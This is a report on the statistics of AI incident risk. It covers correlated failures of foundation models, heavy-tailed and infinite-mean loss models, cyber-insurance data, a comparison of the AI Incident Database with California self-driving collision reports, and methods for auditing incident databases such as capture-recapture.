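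| Systematic | A weakness that several companies share | A developer releases a faulty update to a widely used model | Common risk factors |
| Systemic | Contagion or strategic interaction | A compromised agent passes malicious instructions to other companies' agents | Models of networks and strategic behavior |

Awiszus and colleagues suggest modeling systematic risk with a Cox process, which is a Poisson process whose rate is random. The rate depends on factors that affect many companies, such as the discovery of a flaw in common software. Given the values of those factors, the companies' counts are independent.

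Such factors can change everyone's failure rate without making everyone fail at once. If the 1,000 deployers had a failure rate of 0.5% in half of all years and 1.5% in the other half, the expected number of failures would still be 10, and the standard deviation would be about 6. That is twice what it would be if failures were independent, but far below 70. An analyst could estimate a factor like this from a decade or two of reliable counts, but a failure expected once in 200 years would probably not appear in them.

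Insurers often use "systemic" more loosely. Lopez and Nkameni apply it to any outage that affects all or much of an insurer's portfolio, including one at a shared provider, which Awiszus and colleagues would call systematic. The distinction matters for AI because the two kinds of risk need different remedies. Using several models reduces the damage from a faulty update, but it may not stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents that run on different models.

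### Are foundation models a single point of failure?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build their products. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly insurers' public materials. They identify dependence on a few foundation models as the one new problem for insurability. A single fault could produce claims from every customer of the model at once, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover that outcome. None of the products they examined publicly offers to cover losses that accumulate across many insured companies.

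Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon argues that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but cannot readily price a mistake by an AI provider that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues add that the potential loss has no upper bound, because the number of customers keeps growing. This overstates the problem for any one insurer, which can limit both the payout on each policy and the number of policies it sells. It better describes the risk to society, since someone still has to bear the losses above the policy limits.

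The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter reached a different conclusion in 2025. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, its analysts argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that concerns catastrophe modelers, meaning a shared technology whose failure could disrupt many companies. CyberCube and Cyence, two leading providers of cyber catastrophe models, agreed. They thought companies did not use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough of their revenue, for a failure to be that disruptive. They expected AI mainly to make existing kinds of attack more frequent and severe.

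The same analysts conceded that an outage of ChatGPT could disrupt many businesses that rely on it, that a company downloading an open model also downloads any bug or backdoor in it, and that firms storing training data for many clients are attractive targets. One analyst noted that if AI let an attacker carry out 100 attacks a week instead of 10, the result could begin to resemble a single large event. In the terms used above, the attacker's added capacity would be a common factor that raises everyone's rate.

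The two sides therefore disagree less about concentration than about how much business would stop if a model failed. That depends on how quickly customers could switch to another model, and the 2025 assessment becomes weaker as companies rely on AI for more of their work. Outages are also easier to handle than faults that go unnoticed. Leung and colleagues give the example of an update that makes a model produce false answers to a certain class of prompts. A backup model doesn't protect customers from such a fault until someone notices it.

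Leung and colleagues say it would count against their view if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. They expect providers' indemnities and the use of several models to come before any government scheme. Catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors, would need a measurable trigger, and a trigger such as an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not correspond closely to customers' losses.

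### Heavy tails and infinite means

If an editor merges a thousand failures that cost $30,000 each into one entry of $30 million, the analyst has to estimate how likely an even larger entry is.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a very large size falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The lognormal and Pareto distributions both have heavy tails, but the lognormal always has a finite mean and the Pareto may not. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define the broader class of power-law tails by

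P(X > x) = L(x) / x^α

where α is the tail exponent and L(x) is a factor that hardly changes when x is multiplied by a constant, provided x is large enough. As with the Pareto distribution, the mean is infinite when α is below 1.

Analysts usually estimate such a tail from losses above a high threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which these losses exceed the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

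P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail exponent is 1/ξ. The mean excess is β / (1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. With β at $1 million, the mean excess is $2 million when ξ is 0.5, $10 million when ξ is 0.9 and $100 million when ξ is 0.99, so a small error in ξ can change it tenfold.

If E[X] is infinite, so is E[S] = E[N] × E[X] for any deployer with a positive chance of an incident. Halving the incident rate leaves the expected total infinite, so it can't be used to rank a careful deployer above a careless one. The average of n recorded losses is still finite, but it tends to grow with n, roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), where α is the tail exponent. If α is 0.7, average harm in a database that grew from 160 incidents to 1,600 would typically rise 2.7-fold, even if nothing about the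 incidents had changed.

Chen and Wang defend loss models with an infinite mean against the objection that no real loss can be infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of money. They argue that these models often fit the data better and that imposing a maximum can give unstable results. Suppose losses start at $10,000 and follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7. The mean is about $240,000 if the analyst caps losses at $10 million, $2.1 million with a cap of $10 billion, and $17 million with a cap of $10 trillion. The mean depends largely on the cap, and the analyst may have no way to choose the cap from the data.

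A policy limit caps what an insurer pays. Bardopoulos (2025), in *Cyber-insurance pricing models*, prices cover with the limited expected value, E[min(X, b)], where X is the loss and b is the limit. This is finite even if E[X] is not. *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) points out that full cover without a limit may be impossible when the expected loss is infinite. One partial substitute is parametric insurance, which bases payment on an index available soon after the event rather than on the loss itself.

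Infinite means also reverse the usual benefit of spreading risk. Ten insurers might each face one independent loss and agree to share all ten equally. If the tail exponent is 2, sharing cuts each insurer's chance of a very large loss by about 90%. If it is 0.7, the mean is infinite and sharing doubles that chance, because any one of the ten losses can be so large that even a tenth of it is ruinous. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that sharing independent Pareto losses with infinite means increases the probability of exceeding every threshold, not only very high ones. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, extends such results to other distributions, including discrete versions of the Pareto.

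### What commercial cyber-loss data show

The closest precedent for AI incident records is a commercial database of cyber events from Advisen, a data provider for insurers. Like the AI databases, it draws on news reports, but it also uses government sources and breach notifications, whose coverage changed as states passed new laws. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, analyzed 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, of which only 4,667 (3.5%) had a recorded loss above zero.

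The largest 0.5% of events, about 23, account for roughly half of those losses. If the database had missed them, the average loss would have been about half as large. Shevchenko and colleagues report a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, but these figures match those of a lognormal curve fitted to the data. The averages they list for each type of event imply an actual mean of about $10.8 million.

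Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used the 3,792 losses for which the database also recorded the company's revenue and number of employees. They estimated the tail exponent with the Hill estimator, which compares the k largest losses with a threshold just below them:

α = k / Σ ln(loss / threshold)

With a threshold of $2 million and larger losses of $4 million, $8 million and $16 million, the logarithms sum to 4.16 and the estimate is 3 / 4.16 = 0.72. Without the $16 million loss, it would be 0.96.

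Malavasi and colleagues found exponents below 0.5, which imply an infinite mean, for most types of event and most industries. Chen and Wang cite other cyber studies with estimates of 0.6 to 0.7. An infinite mean is not certain, because a lognormal distribution fitted all the losses better than a generalized Pareto did (AIC 15,657 against 16,188). This comparison would normally carry little weight, since the generalized Pareto is meant only for the tail, but in most categories Malavasi and colleagues applied it to nearly all losses.

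They also calculated what the tails would mean for insuring a large American financial company with capital of $1 billion and cover of up to $100 million per loss. For unauthorized contact or disclosure of personal data, where the estimated exponent was above 1, premiums were low. For malicious data breaches, where it was below 1, the insurer would need more than e^20 (about 485 million) times the company's wealth to accept the premium the company was willing to pay, so in practice no insurer would accept it. For cyber extortion, where the estimates came from only 110 losses, the required wealth fell from about 1,100 times the company's own to a fraction of it within three years. Insurers could hardly raise and release capital that quickly.

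This analysis assumed that count and size were independent. When Malavasi and colleagues replaced each loss with its rank, most of the links they had found between company characteristics and loss size were no longer statistically significant. They concluded that a few extreme losses had probably produced those links.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that had a common cause. They identified more than 150 events with at least two victims and measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The data were consistent with a power law with a tail exponent of 0.74, under which an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

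Henderson and colleagues are more optimistic about insurability. They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would happen about once in 206 years and cost up to $200 billion. Natural disasters have exceeded that amount twice in the past 20 years. The 206-year estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled datasets. Applying the best-fitting exponent directly to their estimate of one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years gives about 127 years instead of 206.

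Stopping at $200 billion also hides the main difficulty, which is that larger events may add even more to the expected annual loss. If losses are proportional to the number of victims, events of $2 trillion are 5.5 times as rare as events of $200 billion but cost ten times as much, so they contribute 1.8 times as much to the expected loss. The same holds for each further tenfold increase, so the expected loss would keep growing until something physically limited the damage. Henderson and colleagues suggest that such limits exist. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers. Losses may also grow more slowly than the number of victims, which would make the tail of dollar losses lighter.

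Past losses are another reason to be cautious about the model, which predicts an event ten times as large as MOVEit about once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine events ten times as large have occurred since 1998. Henderson and colleagues point out that most of those losses date from before 2005 and that the dollar figures are rough, but five years of claims were still a poor guide to the previous three decades.

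### Consequences for AI incident data

Estimating the tail requires far more data than the AI Incident Database (AIID) contains. If 3.5% of its 1,600 to 1,700 entries had a usable dollar amount, the same share as in the Advisen data, an analyst would have about 60 losses. As a rough guide, Chen and Wang suggest using the largest 1% to 5% of the sample, which would be three losses at most. The standard error of the Hill estimator is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of losses used, so an estimate of 0.7 from three losses would have a standard error of 0.4. That is too large to show whether α is above 1, as it must be for the mean to be finite.

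To distinguish an exponent of 0.7 from 1 by two standard errors, an analyst would need about 22 losses in the tail. That would require roughly 440 losses with dollar amounts, or about 12,500 entries if they included dollar amounts at Advisen's rate. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has more entries, but its duplicate entries for large incidents would distort the tail. Ordered severity ratings cannot replace dollar amounts because they only rank harms.

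The reporting filter can also make a tail look heavier than it is. If a large incident's probability of being recorded rises in proportion to x^γ, where x is its size, the recorded sizes have a tail exponent of α − γ instead of α. Suppose the true exponent is 1.2, which gives a finite mean, and an incident ten times as large is 2.5 times as likely to be recorded. Then γ is 0.4, and the recorded sizes would have an exponent of 0.8 and an apparently infinite mean. The distortion disappears only above the size at which nearly every incident is recorded.

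Insurance claims data cannot yet replace these records. Leung and colleagues found no AI insurance product with published figures on how its claims had developed, and two of the main specialist providers had been selling cover for less than two years. Cyber insurance has existed much longer, yet Bardopoulos found that few models of cyber loss sizes used actual loss data. Bardopoulos relied on survey estimates of what data breaches cost, and had to use image software to read some of them off a published graph.

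Until better data exist, it is safer to calculate the average harm per AI incident after capping each incident's harm at a stated amount, and to report it with the median and the number of incidents above fixed sizes. These figures stay finite however heavy the tail of the harm distribution is, but they still depend on which incidents get reported.

Shared failures require a different approach because databases have no record of those that have not happened. Lopez and Nkameni assume that a total cloud outage happens, without trying to estimate its probability, and calculate the insurer's loss from the share of its customers' business that depends on each provider. A similar stress test for AI would need a list of the models each deployer uses and what it uses them for, which incident databases cannot supply.

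## Autonomous vehicles: comparing an incident database with mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI for which researchers have checked an incident database against reports that companies must file by law. *Reporting Collisions*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, gives companies testing self-driving cars on public roads ten days to report any collision that damages property or injures or kills someone. Companies must also report their test mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID), treating California's count as the best available estimate of the true count.

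The comparison showed almost no agreement between the AIID and the mandatory reports. Biased news coverage is only part of the reason. The two sources also cover different vehicles and places, and the AIID has very few incidents a month to compare.

### Monthly counts

The AIID series contains 75 incidents, described in 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. It counts incidents by the date they occurred, since reports arrive 170 days later on average. In the months both sources cover, the AIID has 0 to 4 incidents a month and California has 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts is 0.123. Shifting the AIID series by two months raises it to 0.199, the highest value for any shift of up to six months. Neither correlation is statistically significant, so a uniform delay does not explain the mismatch.

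Even a perfectly fair sample of collisions would have a low correlation with the full count if the sample were small. Suppose California has m collisions a month on average, with variance V, and each has the same probability q of entering the AIID. The correlation between the two counts is then

√[qV / (qV + (1 − q)m)].

With a mean of 10 collisions a month, a standard deviation of 5 and an inclusion probability of 8%, a random sample would have a correlation of only 0.42. The mean and inclusion probability roughly fit the data, but the standard deviation is a guess. If months are independent, the observed correlation has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.34. The AIID therefore probably tracks California's collisions less well than a random sample would, but no sample this small could come close to a correlation of 1.

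### Risk phases and change points

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phase depends on how the month's count compares with the average for the same series and on the trend over three months. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

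κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa could not exceed about 0.40, because at most 39 of the 85 months in the calculation could match. The AIID had no incidents in the other 46, and those months received a phase that California's series never did. Among the 39 months alone, 13 matched, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.15, still poor agreement. The phases are also very sensitive to small counts. Under the published rules, one incident after two months without any is enough for "rapid expansion".

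The paper counts 85 months of overlap, which is wrong, since the period it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, has 74. This is more than a misprint, because the 15.3% agreement is 13 out of 85, and no whole number out of 74 gives that percentage. A period of 85 months from January 2019 would end in January 2026, eleven months after the AIID data stop. If the analysis treated those eleven months as having no incidents, removing them would raise agreement to 17.6% but kappa only to about 0.07. The paper also contradicts itself on California's monthly collisions, giving a range that starts at zero in one place and stating in another that every month had at least one.

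A change point is a date when the average of a series shifts. The study's method, PELT, divides a series into segments to minimize the sum of squared differences between each month's value and its segment's average, plus a penalty for each division. The penalty keeps the method from treating every fluctuation as a change.

| Series | Change points |
|---|---|
| AIID | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
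| California | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

Only two dates appear in both series. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the AIID misses important shifts, such as the one around Cruise's suspension of operations in October 2023. Every date in the table is a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month. If so, only 14 dates were possible, and all the dates in the table could be off by a few months. Picking three of the 14 at random for one series and five for the other would produce at least two matches about 27% of the time, so the two shared dates are weak evidence that the AIID detects real changes.

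### Different vehicles and different places

The AIID series covers much more than the tests that California regulates.

| Kind of event | AIID series | California collision reports | California test mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of self-driving cars in California | Included | Included | Included |
| Robotaxis operating under a commercial permit | Included | Not required | Not required |
| Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
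| Events in other states | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Events other than collisions | Included | Excluded | Not applicable |

The AIID's most severe incidents include an error by the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, neither of which is a collision. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 happened in Arizona. Agarwal and Nene counted more than three times as many AIID incidents for Tesla as for Cruise, so driver assistance could make up a large share of the 75, although the study gives no breakdown.

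Two series with such different contents would probably show low agreement even if the press covered every event. To measure reporting bias, an analyst would first have to restrict the AIID to collisions during permitted tests in California, then look in it for each collision from California's mandatory reports. This would leave so few AIID incidents that monthly correlations would be even less informative than they are now.

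### Incidents per million miles

Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for cars. Abraham and colleagues had California's test mileage for December 2020 to November 2024, which totaled 23.4 million miles. The AIID recorded 39 incidents in that time, or 1.67 per million miles. The estimated rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, which would roughly halve it over four years. But the p-value is 0.274, so if the rate had no trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would occur 27% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.065 to +0.019, so the data are also consistent with a rising rate.

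The study nevertheless suggests that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. But test mileage did not grow steadily. It reached 9,068,861 miles in the year to November 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The next year it fell by about half, to 4,498,066 miles, according to *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

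Commercial robotaxi service may well have grown, but the mileage data don't include it. The DMV explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that companies do not have to file these mileage reports for vehicles operating under deployment permits. When a robotaxi moves from testing to commercial service, the incident rate still includes its incidents but not its miles. This would raise the measured rate even if each mile were as safe as before. Tesla incidents and those in other states also inflate the rate, because their miles were never in the denominator.

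Another weakness of the regression is that it gives every month equal weight, although one incident means a rate of 5 per million miles in a month with 200,000 miles and only 1 per million in a month with a million. A Poisson model with miles as the exposure avoids this. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used such a model for 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Jang estimated each city's rate as a weighted average of its own experience and the whole group's, a standard actuarial technique called credibility. Each city's own data received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. The 39 incidents are too few to support separate rates for each company or year, since even 648 crashes were too few for reliable separate rates in four cities.

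### What a comparison of sizes would need

These comparisons all concern counts. To find out whether the AIID is more likely to include severe crashes, an analyst needs the same measure of harm for the crashes it includes and the ones it leaves out.

The study's severity ratings cannot provide this because they measure impact on national security. Even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber crash were not rated "severe". Abraham and colleagues gave the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 and found a slight increase in weighted severity over time (p = 0.078). They suggest that incidents may be shifting toward higher impact, but two of the three incidents with a weight above 3, the Waze and Tesla cases, were not crashes.

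Federal crash reports are a better source. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The reports include the highest level of injury alleged, which companies must update within a month of learning materially new information. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) combined state and federal records to study injuries. It used ChatGPT to extract details from California's PDF reports, corrected them by hand and put them into the federal format.

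*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduced 3,773 federal filings on automated driving to 2,450 distinct incidents from 2021 to 2026. An analyst could search the AIID for each of these crashes and calculate the share it includes at each injury level. These shares would directly estimate the inclusion probability, p(x).

The counts already give a rough upper limit on the share of federally reported crashes that the AIID includes. Jang's data contain 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and the AIID has 39 incidents from almost the same period. If each of the 39 matched a different crash in Jang's data, the AIID would include about 5% of them. Of the 828 crashes, 103 involved a definite injury or an airbag deployment. Even if all 39 incidents were among these more serious crashes, the AIID would have missed more than 60% of them.

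The federal reports also have problems as a measure of crash severity. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that cannot resume driving itself, so a tow is a poor sign of damage. Injuries depend on whether anyone was in the car, and the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. In a subset of more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied automated vehicle and 14% of those with an empty one. An empty car has no passengers to injure, so the lower figure is a real reduction in harm, but it does not show that the crashes themselves were milder.

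An analyst should also take injuries from the form's dedicated field rather than from the written description. Jang's language model classified 7.5% of injury crashes as too minor to report to the police because the description omitted the injury. An AIID editor or a model working from news articles could make similar mistakes.

Mandatory reports also leave out some crashes, and the criteria for reporting change. NHTSA revised its order in 2025, and Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version drops some required reports and does little about companies that underreport. Injury levels also rank severity without measuring total loss. Insurance claims would supply dollar amounts, but there are few of them. Jang's pricing study cites 11 liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles.

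California may soon have most of the data needed for a joint model of count and size. The DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it had adopted new rules in April. The regulatory text requires companies with vehicles in commercial service to send the state their full federal crash reports and, every quarter, the miles driven in autonomous mode. They must also report when they had no collisions, which would supply the equivalent of an insurer's claim-free policies.

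### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that their models and similar ones are inadequate on their own for judging risk. They propose that panels of experts interpret the data, much as public-health agencies assigned phases to the COVID-19 pandemic when case counts were incomplete.

To show this, they set aside California's records and used the AIID and general knowledge of the industry. They removed Tesla incidents, because a human supervises those cars, and focused on California. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. In their view, this account captures two of the most important change points in California's collision record.

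The demonstration is weak evidence for panels. The researchers already had California's data, and they report no independent panel that judged without seeing it. They also did not assign a phase to each month and calculate kappa, as they had for the model. The first turning point falls before the comparison period, so only two can be checked. Even if both match, three of California's five change points remain undetected, the same number the algorithm missed using the AIID alone.

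They also assume that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. A panel that starts from this assumption could easily overlook a faulty software update that raised the risk per mile. The researchers concede that their approach identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

Expert knowledge clearly helped in one respect, because removing the Tesla incidents corrected a mismatch. But the algorithm never received the corrected data, so the study does not show whether the experts did better because of their judgment or because they had more suitable data. A fair test would give the experts and the algorithm the same incidents, withhold the state's records from the experts until they had committed to a phase for each month, and score both against those records.

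## How to audit an incident database with these methods

Agarwal and Nene recommend regular quality audits of AI incident databases, in which auditors would look for misreporting, misclassification and events that don't meet the database's own definition of an incident. These checks improve individual entries, but they cannot show how many incidents are missing or whether a pattern among the entries also exists among all incidents. A statistical audit can partly answer those questions. The steps below adapt methods from insurance, banking and research on hidden populations to AI incidents.

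| Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Recode entries into comparable incidents | How much of the count comes from duplicates, merging and splitting |
| 2. Choose units and a measure of exposure | Whether incidents grew faster than use |
| 3. Adjust recent periods for late reports, separately for each size level | Whether a recent fall in count or size is only a delay |
| 4. Tabulate incidents by size level, unit and period | Which sizes drive a trend, and where the data are too thin |
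| 5. Test for count-size dependence | An association among recorded incidents |
| 6. Calculate what change in reporting would produce the same association | How easily the reporting filter could explain it |
| 7. Compare with a second record | How likely incidents of each size are to become entries |
| 8. Report bounds | Which conclusions hold under all the stated assumptions |

### An invented example

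Suppose a database has 150 entries from a two-year period on medical chatbots run by two companies, A and B. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditor starts by defining the question. Mengesha and colleagues offer a four-part template: how many risk events occur per period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm? Here, the auditor could ask how many conversations a year between patients and the two chatbots led to harmful advice. The auditor then deletes 20 duplicates, sets aside seven general warnings, and splits two entries that cover 12 separate incidents between them, which leaves 133 incidents.

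Another auditor could reasonably get a different count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people. The whole audit is therefore worth repeating under a second counting rule to see whether the main result changes.

Each unit is one company in one year, and the exposure is the number of conversations. Past reporting delays suggest that the database has so far received 90% of the minor incidents from year 2 and 75% of the severe ones, so the auditor divides those counts by 0.9 and 0.75 respectively.

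| Company | Year | Conversations (millions) | Minor incidents | Severe incidents | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| A | 2 | 20 | 60 (54 so far) | 12 (9 so far) | 17% |
| B | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 10 | 20 (18 so far) | 8 (6 so far) | 29% |

The number of incidents rose from 46 to 100, but the number of conversations doubled. Per million conversations, minor incidents rose from 1.9 to 2.7 and severe ones fell from 1.2 to 0.7. The overall rate rose only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.3, so it would not have shown either change.

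To test whether severity depends on the number of incidents, the auditor can compare the odds that an incident is severe in each year. At company A, these were 10 to 20, or 0.5, in year 1 and 12 to 60, or 0.2, in year 2. The odds ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and company B's is the same. Incidents were less likely to be severe in the year with more incidents, so the dependence is negative. Without the correction for late reports, the odds ratio would have been 0.33, which exaggerates the association.

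If incidents are independent and the delay correction is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.18 to 0.91. This interval is too narrow for data from two companies and one change of year, because a single cause that affected both companies could produce the whole pattern. A real audit would need many more companies and standard errors clustered by company.

Within each year, Company A has more incidents than Company B and a smaller share of severe ones, with an odds ratio of 0.5, but the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.17. A model that combined this comparison with the one over time in a single parameter would not show whether the association came from lasting differences between companies or from changes over time.

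### How far the filter would have to move

The expected number of severe entries is the true number of severe incidents multiplied by their inclusion probability, and the same is true of minor ones. Dividing one by the other gives, for any period,

recorded odds = true odds × (p_severe / p_minor)

where p_severe and p_minor are the inclusion probabilities. Comparing two periods then gives

recorded odds ratio = true odds ratio × change in (p_severe / p_minor).

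The odds ratio, like the average recorded size, stays the same if both inclusion probabilities rise by the same factor. This makes it safer to use than the count when attention to AI rises evenly across all incidents.

In the invented example, the recorded odds ratio is 0.4. If the true odds had not changed at all, p_severe / p_minor must have fallen to 0.4 times its earlier value. Suppose that in year 1 the database included 50% of severe incidents and 2% of minor ones, a ratio of 25. Any of these changes would bring the ratio down to 10:

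- The database includes 5% of minor incidents instead of 2%.
- It includes 20% of severe incidents instead of 50%.
- It includes 3% of minor incidents and 30% of severe ones.

A much smaller change would make the result inconclusive. The confidence interval reaches 0.91, so a 9% fall in the ratio would make the data consistent with no association. A fall of more than 60% would mean the true dependence was positive.

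The calculation shows how large a change in reporting would be needed, but the auditor still has to judge whether it happened. A rise in the reporting rate for minor incidents from 2% to 5% is plausible if one contributor started searching local news. The auditor can check for this by looking at who submitted the additional entries and when, and by repeating the analysis leaving out each major contributor's entries in turn.

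However, leaving out sources is a limited test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recalculated its ratio of incidents to AI use with one or two data sources removed at a time, and the ratio fell from 2023 to 2025 in 44 of the 45 versions. The decline therefore does not depend on any single source. But the ratio would also have fallen in every version if all the sources had missed a growing share of incidents.

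### Estimating the total from two lists

A second record can help measure the filter. The simplest method is capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose list A contains a certain share of all incidents. If being on list B has nothing to do with being on list A, then A should contain the same share of B's incidents:

overlap / list B = list A / total

Rearranging gives

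total = (list A × list B) / overlap.

In the invented example, the database has 18 severe incidents from year 1. Suppose a regulator's file has 15, of which nine are also in the database. The database then contains 9/15 = 60% of the regulator's incidents. If it also contains 60% of all severe incidents from that year, there were 18/0.6 = 30 in total. Together the two lists contain 24 different incidents, so about six are missing from both.

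The method fails badly when the same incidents are easy for both lists to find. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur, of which 100 are newsworthy, and each list independently catches 80% of the newsworthy incidents and 2% of the rest:

| Incidents | True number | On each list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Others | 900 | 18 | 0.36 |
| All | 1,000 | 98 | 64.36 |

The estimated total is 98 × 98 / 64.36, or about 149 incidents. Because two thirds of each list also appears on the other, each seems to contain about two thirds of all incidents, but it actually contains less than 10%.

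The estimate also does not track changes in the true total well. If the number of other incidents doubled to 1,800, the true total would rise by 90% but the estimate by only 39%, to about 208.

If every count equaled its expected value, applying the formula separately to newsworthy and other incidents would give the right totals, 100 and 900. But the expected overlap for the other incidents is only 0.36, so about 70% of the time none of them would appear on both lists, and the formula would divide by zero. The auditor would also need to know which incidents were newsworthy without relying on whether they made the news.

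The two lists in this example were at least independent within each group, but the AI incident databases AIID and AIM share many news sources, which raises the overlap further. In the extreme case where both lists contained the same 98 incidents, the estimate would be 98.

Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the formula overestimate the total. This might happen if one list relied on English-language news and the other on Chinese-language news. Failing to recognize the same incident on both lists has the same effect. If the auditor missed ten of the 64 matches, the estimate would rise from 149 to about 177. Matching AI incidents would be laborious because the AIID and AIAAIC number their incidents separately and, according to Agarwal and Nene, share only six data fields, including the title, the date and the companies involved.

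### Failures that the estimate does not reveal

Capture-recapture can give wrong estimates without any sign of error in its results. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used it to count actions by AI agents that were missing from the agents' logs. A separate program counted every action, so the true number was known. In simulations with three logs, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time when the logs lost records at random. Theodoro then raised the loss rate for actions that one of the logs could not record. The intervals contained the true number 65% of the time when the rate was a tenth higher, and 19% of the time when it was a fifth higher. They hardly became wider, so an analyst without the true count would not have noticed the error.

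Matching errors caused a similar problem. In one set of simulations, intervals contained the true number 95% of the time when exact identifiers linked the records, but only 40% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. Auditors have to use this less reliable kind of matching for incident databases.

In a live test where real software failures caused the losses, the method's interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But this depended on combining two activity logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end. With the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Two news-based databases resemble the two activity logs. A hospital's patient-safety records or a court's files would be closer to the record of changes, because incidents enter them by a route other than news coverage.

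The second record must also contain incidents, not just descriptions of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues match AI incidents to company filings by type of risk, so a match means that the company disclosed that type of risk, whether or not it mentioned the incident. They also cannot tell whether an incident missing from the filings cost the company nothing or had an undisclosed cost. A developer's own logs are more direct but still incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

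For some AI systems, mandatory reports can serve as the second record. As with the car crashes described earlier, the auditor can calculate the share of these reports that the database includes at each size level and check whether it changes. Suppose the regulator's file in the invented example also contains 200 minor incidents a year, and that once all late reports have arrived, the database includes four of those from year 1 and ten from year 2. Its inclusion probability for minor incidents would have risen from 2% to 5%. If it still included 60% of severe incidents, p_severe / p_minor would have fallen from 30 to 12, exactly enough to explain the whole association. The evidence for the rise would be weak, however, because an increase at least this large among 14 matches would occur about 9% of the time even if the inclusion probability had not changed.

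### Bounds when the lists depend on each other

An auditor who doubts that two lists are independent can state how strongly they might be related and calculate a range. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, do this for hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs in Brussels. For two lists, their approach gives

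total = number on either list + OR × (only on A × only on B) / number on both

where OR is the odds ratio between the lists. An odds ratio of 1 means that they are independent and gives the usual estimate. A value above 1 means that incidents on one list are more likely to be on the other.

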